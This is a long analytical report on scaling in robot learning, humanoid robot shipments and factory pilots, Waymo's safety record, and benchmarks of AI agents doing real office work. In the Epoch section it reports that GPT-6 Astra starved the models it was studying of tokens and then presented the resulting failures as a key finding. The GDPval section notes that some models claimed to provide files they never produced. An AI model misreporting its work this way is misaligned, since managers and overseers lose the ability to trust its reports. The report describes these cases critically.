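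| Chore | Successes in 140 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 94 | 67% |
| Folding four towels and putting them in a basket | 87 | 62% |
| Putting 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 | 40% |
| All three | 237 of 420 | 56% |

A model with the same design and fine-tuning data, but without pretraining on Index, succeeded about 9% of the time. The rise from 9% to 56% is large, but it overstates the benefit of Index because the weaker model started from random weights. Most robot policies, including Figure's previous model, Helix 02, start from a vision-language model. Xiaomi's comparison model did too, and it reached 26% on a different set of chores. Figure's test therefore shows that pretraining on recordings of people is far better than no pretraining, but not how much it adds to the usual training on web images and text.

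Ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) also reports that, with half as much task data, Helix 2.5 did as well in the 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had done at a single site where Figure had collected training data. This is closer to the reduction in data that a customer would notice, although the two models differ in more than their pretraining.

Figure also announced a scaling law for transfer from people to humanoids. It pretrained models on four portions of Index, each twice the size of the one before, and the action error fell with every doubling. A curve fitted to the results from the three smaller portions predicted the error for the largest, missing by about 0.5% of the total change. However, this tested the curve only one doubling ahead, and only for action error. The success rates that GeekPark reports compare only a model with Index pretraining and one without it, so they don't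 show how success changes with the amount of data.

### The dispute over generalisation

Two competitors objected. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot failed almost half the time and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon who is now developing humanoids, argued that Figure's own numbers prove that learning by imitation does not generalise, because a system generalises only if it works in a new place every time.

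Zhao is right about usefulness, because a family would not leave a robot alone with the towels if it failed to finish the job 38% of the time. Sunday has reported that its own model folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%). But GeekPark notes that each of those trials involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row and put them all in a basket.

The length of the chores explains much of the failure. If each towel is an independent step, 62% success on four towels means about 89% on each. The same calculation gives about 94% for each toy. To put away 14 toys with 99% reliability, the robot would need to succeed on each one about 99.93% of the time. Helix 2.5 therefore handles single items more reliably than its overall score suggests, but it is still far from dependable.

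Ensslen's definition is too strict, since it would also rule out most people. Figure says the robot succeeded at least once in each of the 30 homes, which would be very unlikely if it had only memorised its training rooms. A more serious limit is that the homes may not have varied much. GeekPark's reporter thought they still looked a lot like 30 well-lit show flats.

GeekPark also suggests that GPT-6 has changed what people expect from generalisation, because it can often learn from a failed attempt, whereas a policy trained by imitation may repeat the same movement. Helix 2.5 corrects some errors, such as by stepping back and changing its stance, or walking round to the other side of a bed. If the model lacks deeper understanding, more data of the same kind may help less and less. Figure can test this soon, because Index is growing by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or roughly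 18 million hours a year.

### What robots learn from video of people

Generalist and Figure both rely on recordings of people, but neither has shown which skills those recordings improve. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a more controlled way, keeping about 350 hours of robot data fixed and adding between 1% and 100% of about 1,850 hours of first-person human video. Every model was trained for the same amount and saw the robot data equally often, so any difference between models came from the human video.

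The hundredfold increase helped robots predict where to move their wrists. A VLA's error in wrist position fell by 20% on recordings from a real two-handed robot and by 15% on recordings from a simulated one. The increase did not consistently help robots predict how to turn the wrist or place the fingers. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because software cannot track fingers in video accurately enough, and because human and robot hands need different small adjustments once they touch an object.

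This result supports part of Brooks's argument. Video seems to teach robots where to reach, but much less about how to use their fingers. The result also fits an earlier one in Figure's *Project Go-Big*, where a robot learned from human video alone to walk through cluttered homes, a task that requires no finger control. Generalist's recording devices may capture hand movements better than ordinary video, so its models may not have the same weakness.

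The effect on task completion was small. After further training on a simulated robot, the VLA's success rate rose from 38.3% with the least human video to 43.8% with the most. For a second kind of model, which also predicts future video, the rate rose from 39.6% to 45.4%. With 240 trials for each figure, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

The variety of the data mattered much more than the amount. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their mixture of sources with a similar amount of video from a single collection, the error in wrist position was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high. They caution that the source of the human video may not explain the whole gap. But Generalist also found that the quality and diversity of data mattered more than the number of hours.

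Hours of raw video can overstate the amount of useful training data. Yuan and colleagues started with about 18,000 hours and kept only a tenth after removing clips with unusable images or hand tracking. If the same fraction of other collections is usable, the few million hours of first-person video that Jang counts may contain only a few hundred thousand hours of useful training data.

Better labelling methods might make more video usable for training. In *RynnVLA-Latent*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to describe the motion between two video frames as a set of numbers, without knowing any robot commands. They used it to label 30,100 hours of video of people, real robots and simulated robots. They then trained a policy with 4 billion parameters to predict these numbers, and later to predict the commands for a particular robot. They report that the policy improved with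 more video. It reached 84.7% on LIBERO-Plus without special training for that benchmark, about the same as GPT-6 Astra with demonstrations in its prompt.

### Models that predict what happens next

The clearest scaling law for robots comes from a different kind of model, the world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. A robot can use one to compare possible movements and choose the one with the best predicted result, without imitating anyone.

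*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) trained world models on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot. It left the vision encoder unchanged and trained the world model to predict the next image features from the current ones and the robot's movement. The robot planned each task from a picture of the finished result. It searched possible sequences of movements for the one whose predicted outcome came closest to the picture.

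The researchers varied the size of the model from 22 million to 8 billion parameters and the computing power used for training, C, by a factor of almost 5,000. The prediction error followed this curve:

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

Unlike in an ordinary power law, the exponent here changes as C grows, at a rate set by γ. On recordings from a real robot arm, E was 0.218, α was 1.91 and γ was 0.023. Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the errors of two larger ones. Its predictions were off by 0.0006 on average, compared with 0.0020 for an ordinary power law. Because they published the constants and tested the forecast on much larger models, their results are better evidence of predictability than Generalist or Figure has offered.

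The curve also gives reason for caution, because it is nearly flat at the end. At the largest amount of computing power E. Zholus and colleagues used, the fitted error is within a few per cent of the floor, and they conclude that their models are close to the limit of their present data and training method. Changing the method lowered the floor. When they spent the last part of training on predictions ten steps ahead instead of two, partly with sharper images, the larger models had much lower error.

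Prediction error also became a better guide to success after that change. With the original training, small models often beat large ones at steering a simulated arm around an obstacle, even though the large ones had lower error. When the models were trained on longer predictions, success rose clearly with computing power. A robot has to plan many steps ahead to get around an obstacle, and the original training gave the models little practice at that.

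Some abilities appeared only after a certain amount of training. No model could push an object towards a target until training had used about 10^22 calculations, although prediction error had been falling smoothly long before that. On a real robot arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and moved them to a new place in 27%. The rates for a model half its size were 60%, 30% and 21%.

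### Transfer between tasks and bodies

A company will get much more from its data if skills carry over to new tasks and robots. Xiaomi fine-tuned its model on four new tasks, including refilling a printer and loading a washing machine, using an average of nine hours of data per task. The model succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 40% for π0.5. Pretraining seems to reduce the data a new task requires, although π0.5 also differs in design.

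Moving a model to a new robot body is harder. Besides the recordings from hand-held grippers, the finished Xiaomi model needed about 10,000 more hours of data, most of it from the company's own robots. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, Nvidia's GR00T model succeeded in 14% of trials on one brand of robot but only 3% to 6% on the other three. They attribute the difference to the large amount of data from the first brand in the model's pretraining.

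A robot's success can also depend on how the task is worded. In tests by Zholus and colleagues, π0.5 moved an object to a new place in 53% of trials but never succeeded when told to lift one. They suspect that "lift" rarely occurs in the data used to fine-tune the model. A robot that had learned the skill in general would not have this problem.

Physical Intelligence describes its π0.7 model, released in April 2026, as a "step-change in generalization". Even if that is accurate, a sudden improvement does not show that robot models improve predictably with more data. In October, the company began letting customers fine-tune its latest models on their own data, which suggests that many jobs still need such data. There is also some evidence that pretraining improves transfer. Yuan and colleagues cite a finding by Kareer and colleagues, including Physical Intelligence's Sergey Levine, that robot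 models learn more from human video after pretraining on diverse robot data.

### How far the curves reach

Robot researchers have measured scaling over a much narrower range than language researchers have.

| Models | What grew | By a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | Hours of teleoperation | 7 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Hours from hand-held grippers | 8 |
| Helix 2.5 | Recordings of people | 8 |
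| Models in EgoStudy | Hours of human video | 100 |
| RoboJEPA | Computing power | about 5,000 |
| Language models, in Kaplan and colleagues' widest test | Computing power | more than 10 million |

Xiaomi's results show that almost any smooth curve will fit a range as short as an eightfold increase. The studies all found that more data helps, and for Figure's and Meta's models, a curve fitted to smaller training runs correctly predicted the error of larger ones. These results don't establish that the same curve will hold for another thousandfold increase.

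When models shared a design and training method, lower action error usually came with more success on robots, for both Generalist and Xiaomi. Across different designs or methods, action error can be misleading, as it was in Cowling's experiments and in the obstacle test. A company can therefore use action error to decide how much more data to buy for its current model, but not to choose between two different kinds of model.

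The results from the largest datasets come from companies that are raising money or selling robots. Generalist and Figure chose their own tasks and used private data. Wu and colleagues also work for a robotics company, but they released their model and test data, so others can check the results. EgoStudy, an academic paper, has the tightest controls and found the smallest gains, though it used a tiny fraction of the companies' data.

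The claim that scaling works on robot data is much better supported now than when Goldberg described the data gap. Pretraining on recordings of movement, including people's, clearly helps real robots in places they have never seen. But they still succeed there 50% to 80% of the time, while the 99% results come from tasks for which the robot had its own training data. Xiaomi could extend its test fivefold without recording anything new, but the two curves that fit its results would then be only about two percentage points apart, so the researchers would need several thousand trials to tell which one is right.

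## How well robots work outside the laboratory

Manufacturers shipped more humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Most went to stages, classrooms, laboratories and centres that record training data. A few thousand went to factories and warehouses, where the best of them come close to human reliability at a single repetitive task. Driverless taxis have a much longer public record and good safety figures, but cars avoid touching things, while most other robots have to handle them.

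### Who buys humanoid robots

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely, probably because analysts define a humanoid differently. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026), Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body put the figure at more than 40,000 for China alone (China Economic Net, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). The three research firms roughly agree, so a total of 20,000 to 25,000 seems more likely.

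Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown by use. The last column shows each share as a number of robots, out of 22,000.

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
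| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

IDC's figures are similar. It put research, education, performances and government data-collection centres at 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% in 2025. Smart Analytics Global, however, found that "industrial and commercial" uses made up more than 70%. The firms may be using different labels. If renting out robots for performances counts as commercial, so would every category in Counterpoint's table except data and research, and those categories add up to about 70%.

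Many of the robots in the data category help train other robots. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a centre in the city of Cixi where 40 robots practise tasks from nine local industries. Its operators expect more than 90 hours of useful training a day, or just over two hours from each robot. That would total about 33,000 hours a year, and Generalist has already collected about 15 times that amount.

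Conventional robots are far more common than humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics 2025*, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots at work in 2024, including 542,000 installed that year. Most of them repeat programmed movements in a fixed place. The humanoids deployed in manufacturing in the first half of 2026 equal less than 0.1% of that total.

### Factory and warehouse pilots

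The best-known Western pilot took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Two Figure 02 robots picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture, and a conventional robot arm then welded them, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, over an 11-month project. The running time equals 125 ten-hour shifts, about six months of weekdays for one robot. It is shorter than the project partly because the project began with testing.

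The pilot had goals for speed, accuracy and the number of human interventions. The totals don't measure how often someone had to step in, which a factory manager would need to know before buying a hundred robots. But BMW Group was satisfied enough to plan a second project, in which the newer Figure 03 will put parts in the right order for assembly.

Agility's Digit has done paid work in a commercial warehouse for longer. Agility Robotics announced in *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) that its robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes at a site in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. The deployment began in mid-2024, so the robots moved only a small number of boxes per working day, under 300 on average.

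Chinese companies have published more detailed results. Those in the table come from Xinhua and from Gasgoo's *Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026).

| Robot | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's humanoid, in its car plant | Fitting self-tapping nuts | 98% success, about one point below people |
| Xiaomi's humanoid, in its car plant | Sorting console covers and folding bins | 90% success |
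| Aitu, in garment factories | Separating pieces of fabric | 97% success with one type of fabric |
| PIABOT G2, at an electronics manufacturer | Repeated production tasks | 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error |
| PIABOT G2, on a seat-belt line | Tapping holes in aluminium parts | As little as 12.9 seconds, against about 18 for a worker |

Xiaomi's one-point gap means that if people succeed 99% of the time and the robot 98%, the robot fails twice as often. PIABOT's error-free shift is more impressive. With no failures in 2,283 similar tasks, the true failure rate is probably below 0.13%. But the company chose which shift to report, and one day cannot show how the robot performs after months of dust and wear. The seat-belt time is also a best case. If the robot could maintain that speed, it would finish about 40% more parts an hour than the worker.

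Unitree, which sells humanoid robots, has worked with car factories since 2024. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, says its robots there do only simple assembly, work less efficiently than people and need retraining for each new task. Gasgoo contrasts this with a humanoid that ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in August 2026, faster than Usain Bolt's record, though running fast on a flat track requires little of the skill that assembly does.

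The pilots and Wang's account are compatible. Engineers can make a robot reliable at one workstation by choosing the task carefully and training the robot for it, but they must repeat much of that effort at the next one. Lou Lingtong, who runs Aitu, says robots perform individual processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people. He expects factories to spend until 2028 proving that robots work in single processes, and to start combining tasks on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030.

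### What a robot's work costs

Aitu estimates that its robot pays for itself in about 18 months, which would satisfy many factory owners. Koetsier reports that the average price of a humanoid fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, though factory models probably cost more. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* reports that manufacturing accounted for 17% of humanoid revenue in 2025 but 13% of shipments in early 2026.

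The cost of a robot's work depends as much on its speed and running time as on its purchase price. Suppose a factory robot costs $60,000 and works 2,000 hours a year for three years. That comes to $10 an hour, before electricity, repairs and supervision. If the robot works half as fast as a person, the work a person does in an hour costs $20. If it matches a person's speed and runs two shifts a day over the same three years, the cost falls to $5.

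Supervision can cost more than the robot. If one technician earning $30 an hour looks after three robots, that adds $10 to each robot's hourly cost. Companies that want to replace workers have to reduce how often a robot needs help, even if the robot becomes very cheap.

### Robots in homes

Few humanoids work in homes. Some Chinese makers have begun selling small, cheap models online for children's education and companionship, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). These models don't need to do housework. Smart Analytics Global does not expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a mass market within five years. Helix 2.5 often fails in unfamiliar homes, which suggests why.

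In October 2025, 1X, a company founded in Norway, began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot that could not yet do most chores by itself. For a chore that NEO has not learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee steers it remotely and sees through its cameras. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the robot for *I Tried the Robot That's Coming to Live With You* (2025). An operator controlled NEO during every chore she saw, and loading three items into a dishwasher took five minutes.

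Remote help gives 1X recordings from real homes, the kind of data that Levine hopes will steadily improve robots. But a company that needs one operator per robot is selling remote human labour. How much remote help a robot needs per hour is therefore a better measure of progress than the number of robots delivered.

### How errors add up over a long job

By the formula from Sinha and colleagues, a robot that cannot repair mistakes and succeeds at 99% of steps would finish a 50-step chore, such as clearing a kitchen, about 61% of the time. A robot that succeeds at 99.9% of steps would finish it about 95% of the time. An observer would have to watch hundreds of attempts at a single step to tell the two robots apart.

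Recovery changes the calculation. Let p be the chance of getting a step right and r the share of failures that the robot notices and repairs. The effective success rate per step is then:

p + (1 − p)·r

If p is 99% and r is 90%, the result is 99.9%, so repairing nine out of ten mistakes is as good as making a tenth as many.

| Success per step | 50 steps, no recovery | Half of failures repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
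|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 28% | 78% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |

A clumsy robot that recovers well from mistakes can outperform a more precise one that never checks its work. But it has to notice its mistakes, which GPT-6 Astra often did not do, and they have to be reversible, like dropping a towel rather than smashing a plate. On a production line, a robot that places a part correctly but late may still hold up everyone else.

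The formula treats failures as independent, but real failures often share a cause, such as poor light or an unusually slippery object. Failures then cluster in a few difficult jobs, so more of the other jobs finish without a failure than the table predicts. Retrying helps less in the difficult jobs because the cause of the first failure is still there.

People can fix the mistakes that a robot can't recover from on its own. Suppose each 50-step job takes ten minutes. At 99% reliability per step, the robot makes about three mistakes an hour. If a remote operator needs two minutes to fix each one, one operator can handle at most ten robots, and fewer in practice because some robots will need help at the same time. At 99.9%, the limit rises to a hundred. Customers might notice little difference, but the less reliable robots need ten times as many operators.

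### What driverless cars can teach

Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

For this comparison, Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and divides them by the miles its cars have driven. It estimates the human rate from police crash records and mileage in the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate, because US government researchers estimate that roughly a third of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be nearly three-quarters lower than the human rate. But the human average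 includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat.

Even 270 million miles are too few to learn much about deaths. Americans have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to have about three in 270 million. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's cars have driven for some 13 million hours, about 10,000 times as long as Figure's robots ran at BMW. No maker of general robots is close to having this much evidence about rare accidents.

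Robots that perform well on average can still fail in strange ways. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued service on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Because the cars share software, a fault in one may be present in all of them, though a single update can also correct it across the fleet.

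Makers of other robots could copy Waymo's gradual expansion. Waymo started in a few areas, added cities and freeways later, and kept remote staff available to give a car guidance when its software couldn't handle a situation. It also operates its own fleet, so it can disable an ability within hours. A company that has sold thousands of household robots may find that harder.

Waymo's safety record does not carry over to general robots. A taxi does one job, on roads with painted lanes and published rules, and mainly has to avoid touching anything, whereas a household robot has to touch nearly everything it works with. A car in trouble can usually stop, although that can be dangerous on a freeway. A humanoid carrying a pan of hot oil has no equally simple response, and it may fall on someone if it loses power.

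The two kinds of machine also need different tests. Waymo can compare its injury crash rate with a well-measured rate for human drivers, but nobody keeps similar records of how often people drop plates or trap a child's fingers in a drawer. A robot could have a perfect safety record because it moves too slowly to be useful, so makers would have to report injuries alongside how much work the robot completed and how much human help it needed.

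### Limits that better models will not remove

Some obstacles would remain even if a robot always chose the right movement. Lou compares handling fabric to "picking up tofu", because too much force deforms it and too little lets it slip. A better model might judge the force more accurately, but that would help only if the hand could measure and apply it. Brooks's concern about touch sensors therefore applies to factories as well as homes.

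Robots also have to withstand long use. Xinhua reports that continuous operation strains components and makes heat hard to control, while dust and reflections interfere with cameras. In GPT-6 Astra's trials, repeated grasping alone made a robot hand very hot. If a humanoid has 40 joints and each lasts 20,000 hours on average, a joint will fail about every 500 hours, or every 50 ten-hour shifts. Smoother movements could reduce the wear, but someone would still have to stock and fit spare parts.

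Batteries limit working time too. Unitree says its G1 humanoid runs for about two hours on a battery, so a ten-hour shift would take five full batteries. UBTECH's Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes, which solves most of the problem in a factory but requires extra batteries and a charging station. Wheeled robots and fixed arms can avoid much of the problem because they don't use energy to stay upright.

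Safety approval is slower to change. Engineers can usually make a factory arm safe by cutting its power and locking its brakes, but a two-legged robot falls over if its motors stop. It needs a way to stop moving while keeping its balance, and its maker has to persuade regulators and customers that this will work next to people. According to Xinhua, the lack of common safety standards and interfaces already raises the cost of installing robots. A policy that keeps learning is even harder to certify, because each update could alter behaviour that inspectors have already approved.

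Trade rules may also keep robots out of some markets. TechRepublic reports that the US generally no longer grants new foreign-made models of advanced robots the authorisation they need for import or sale, though conditional approvals are possible. Chinese companies make more than 95% of humanoids, so US buyers may have to wait for domestic factories to grow.

### Production plans and deliveries

Western makers have built far fewer humanoids than they planned. In March 2025, Elon Musk told Tesla's staff that he hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus robots that year. Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer, according to estimates by the research firm Omdia reported in Fortune (2026).

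Chinese makers have done better. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and had built 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). UBTECH raised its 2026 target for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. It delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half, so to meet the target it would have to make at least 4,000 Walker S robots in the second.

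Forecasters have raised their estimates of robot shipments. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). In April, IDC (2026) expected annual shipments worldwide to pass 510,000 by 2030, and by September it expected more than 750,000. Shipments would have to nearly double every year for four years to reach that level from Counterpoint's forecast of 50,000 for 2026.

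Expectations for factories are higher still. Wan Xin, head of strategy at the logistics-robot company UQI, told a conference that Chinese carmakers alone would need at least 750,000 humanoids within three to five years, enough to replace 15% of their workers. Counterpoint counted about 2,800 humanoids going to manufacturers worldwide in the first half of 2026. At that pace, supplying 750,000 would take more than 130 years. Wan's company sells robots to car plants, and his estimate assumes that robots will soon be good enough to replace those workers.

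For now, the supply of robot bodies does not seem to be the main constraint. Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) reports that Unitree's robots still go mainly to commercial shows and research rather than large-scale production work. *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (胡, 2026) reports that the company's research spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.5 times what it was a year earlier, an increase Unitree attributes largely to developing AI models for its robots.

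## How much real office work AI completes

AI agents that work on computers avoid much of what holds robots back, because they don't need hands, batteries or spare parts. But estimates of how much office work they can complete vary widely. In autumn 2025, the best model in one test did at least as well as human experts on almost half the assignments, while the best agent in another test completed 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, the best result in the second test had risen to 41.3%, but Epoch AI found that month that no model met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

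### Single assignments and whole projects

The high score came from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test covering 44 occupations done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 assignments based on their own work. Each assignment requires a finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the assignments, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

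The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. A model whose work was as good as the humans' would score slightly above 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, so quality was partly a matter of taste. When experts preferred the human's work, it was usually because the model had not fully followed the instructions. Some models wrote that they would provide a file but never produced it.

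GDPval tests models on office tasks that someone has already defined exactly, which leaves out much of what makes office work hard. The prompt contains everything the model needs, and the model gets one attempt. No task requires it to ask a client questions, use a firm's private software or know how the office normally does things. In a separate experiment, models did worse when the prompt gave them less context.

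The test with the low score, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 complete freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best agent completed 2.5% of them. A project counts as completed if human evaluators judge the agent's files to be at least as good as those a paid professional delivered. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork and took them a median of 11.5 hours.

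Those projects are longer than GDPval's assignments, but not by enough to explain a nineteenfold difference. The kind of work matters more, because many of the freelance projects involve video, music, architecture or 3D design, where the agent has to operate professional software and notice when something looks or sounds wrong. GDPval covers a much wider range of occupations. Neither is a random sample of office work, and a typical office employee probably spends little time on 3D design.

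### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the July 2026 results. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, the industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) reports the scores that Anthropic published for newer models in November.

| Model or agent | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
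| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5 instead of 15.8%. According to 新智元, US export controls interrupted its evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. The 16.1% figure matches 35 successes out of 218, and 15.8% matches 38 out of 240, so evaluators probably finished the missing projects later and accepted three more.

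Part of the increase comes from changes to the test setup. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor when the work required one. It also added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. So the July scores are easier to compare with one another than with the 2.5% from 2025, although the computing budgets still differed. The limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more per token.

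The models have also improved at operating software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its screen, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41.3% by about six percentage points either way, so Fable 5.2's lead over the other models is real. The top score has doubled about every three months, but from 41.3% it can double only once more. The same release improved robot control. Hinchcliffe reports that in Anthropic's own tests on simulated RoboDojo tasks, Fable 5.2 succeeded 64.9% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%. This supports Isola's expectation that one update to a general model could improve many kinds of work at once.

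### Somebody has to check the work

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers calibrated the judge on older models, and its average for those models was about right. But it then judged 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work acceptable, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice their figure, though it ranked the models in roughly the right order.

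One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge could go wrong. The client had asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to discover this, and current agents are weak at using such software.

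A firm that uses agents faces the same problem, because checking takes time. Let H be the hours an expert needs to do a task, R the hours needed to check an agent's version, and w the chance that this version is good enough. If the expert starts from scratch whenever the agent fails, the average time per task is:

R + (1 − w)·H

Suppose the task takes seven hours and checking takes one. If w is 15.8%, as for Fable 5, the average time is 6.9 hours, so the agent saves almost nothing. If w is 41.3%, the average falls to 5.1 hours, which saves more than a quarter of the time. An agent can therefore improve for a long time before it is worth using, and then quickly become useful. Patwardhan and colleagues used a similar calculation for GDPval and found that models could already save experts time and money. The saving disappears if the expert misses serious mistakes, but it grows if a failed attempt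 is still a useful draft.

The computing cost per accepted project also depends on the success rate. The 240 freelance projects were worth just over $144,000, or about $600 each. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in computing. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, it would have cost about $360. Most projects did not reach the spending limit, so the real costs were lower.

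### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching AI data centres and designing research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

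Epoch graded the models' work with rubrics, lists of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead in October, each meeting an average of 65% of a task's requirements. Epoch would still have rejected any of this work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

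A model can have a high rubric score and still finish few tasks, because one unmet requirement can make a whole task fail, just as one failed step can ruin a robot's chore. The unmet requirements may also be the hardest. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens to finish their answers, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusion would have been misled. Fable 5.1 made a less dangerous mistake. It had many examples of Epoch's style but designed a chart too crowded to read easily, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one.

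*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. None met Epoch's employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on Epoch's index of general capabilities.

This can be reconciled with Fable 5.2's 41.3% on freelance projects. Epoch is looking for a model that meets its standard reliably, and an employee whose work was acceptable 41% of the time would not do so either. Freelance projects also come with a client's brief, while some of Epoch's tasks require the worker to decide which question is worth asking.

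Epoch's score may also understate progress, because its staff removed a basic chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score could stay well below 100% while AI takes over more of the work.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers actually gave its agents. It estimates that in October the agents, working without human help, completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

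Success depended heavily on the type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded in 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed in 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring requires noticing when a familiar measurement goes wrong, while inference code has many connected parts that must work together quickly, and one mistake can break the whole system.

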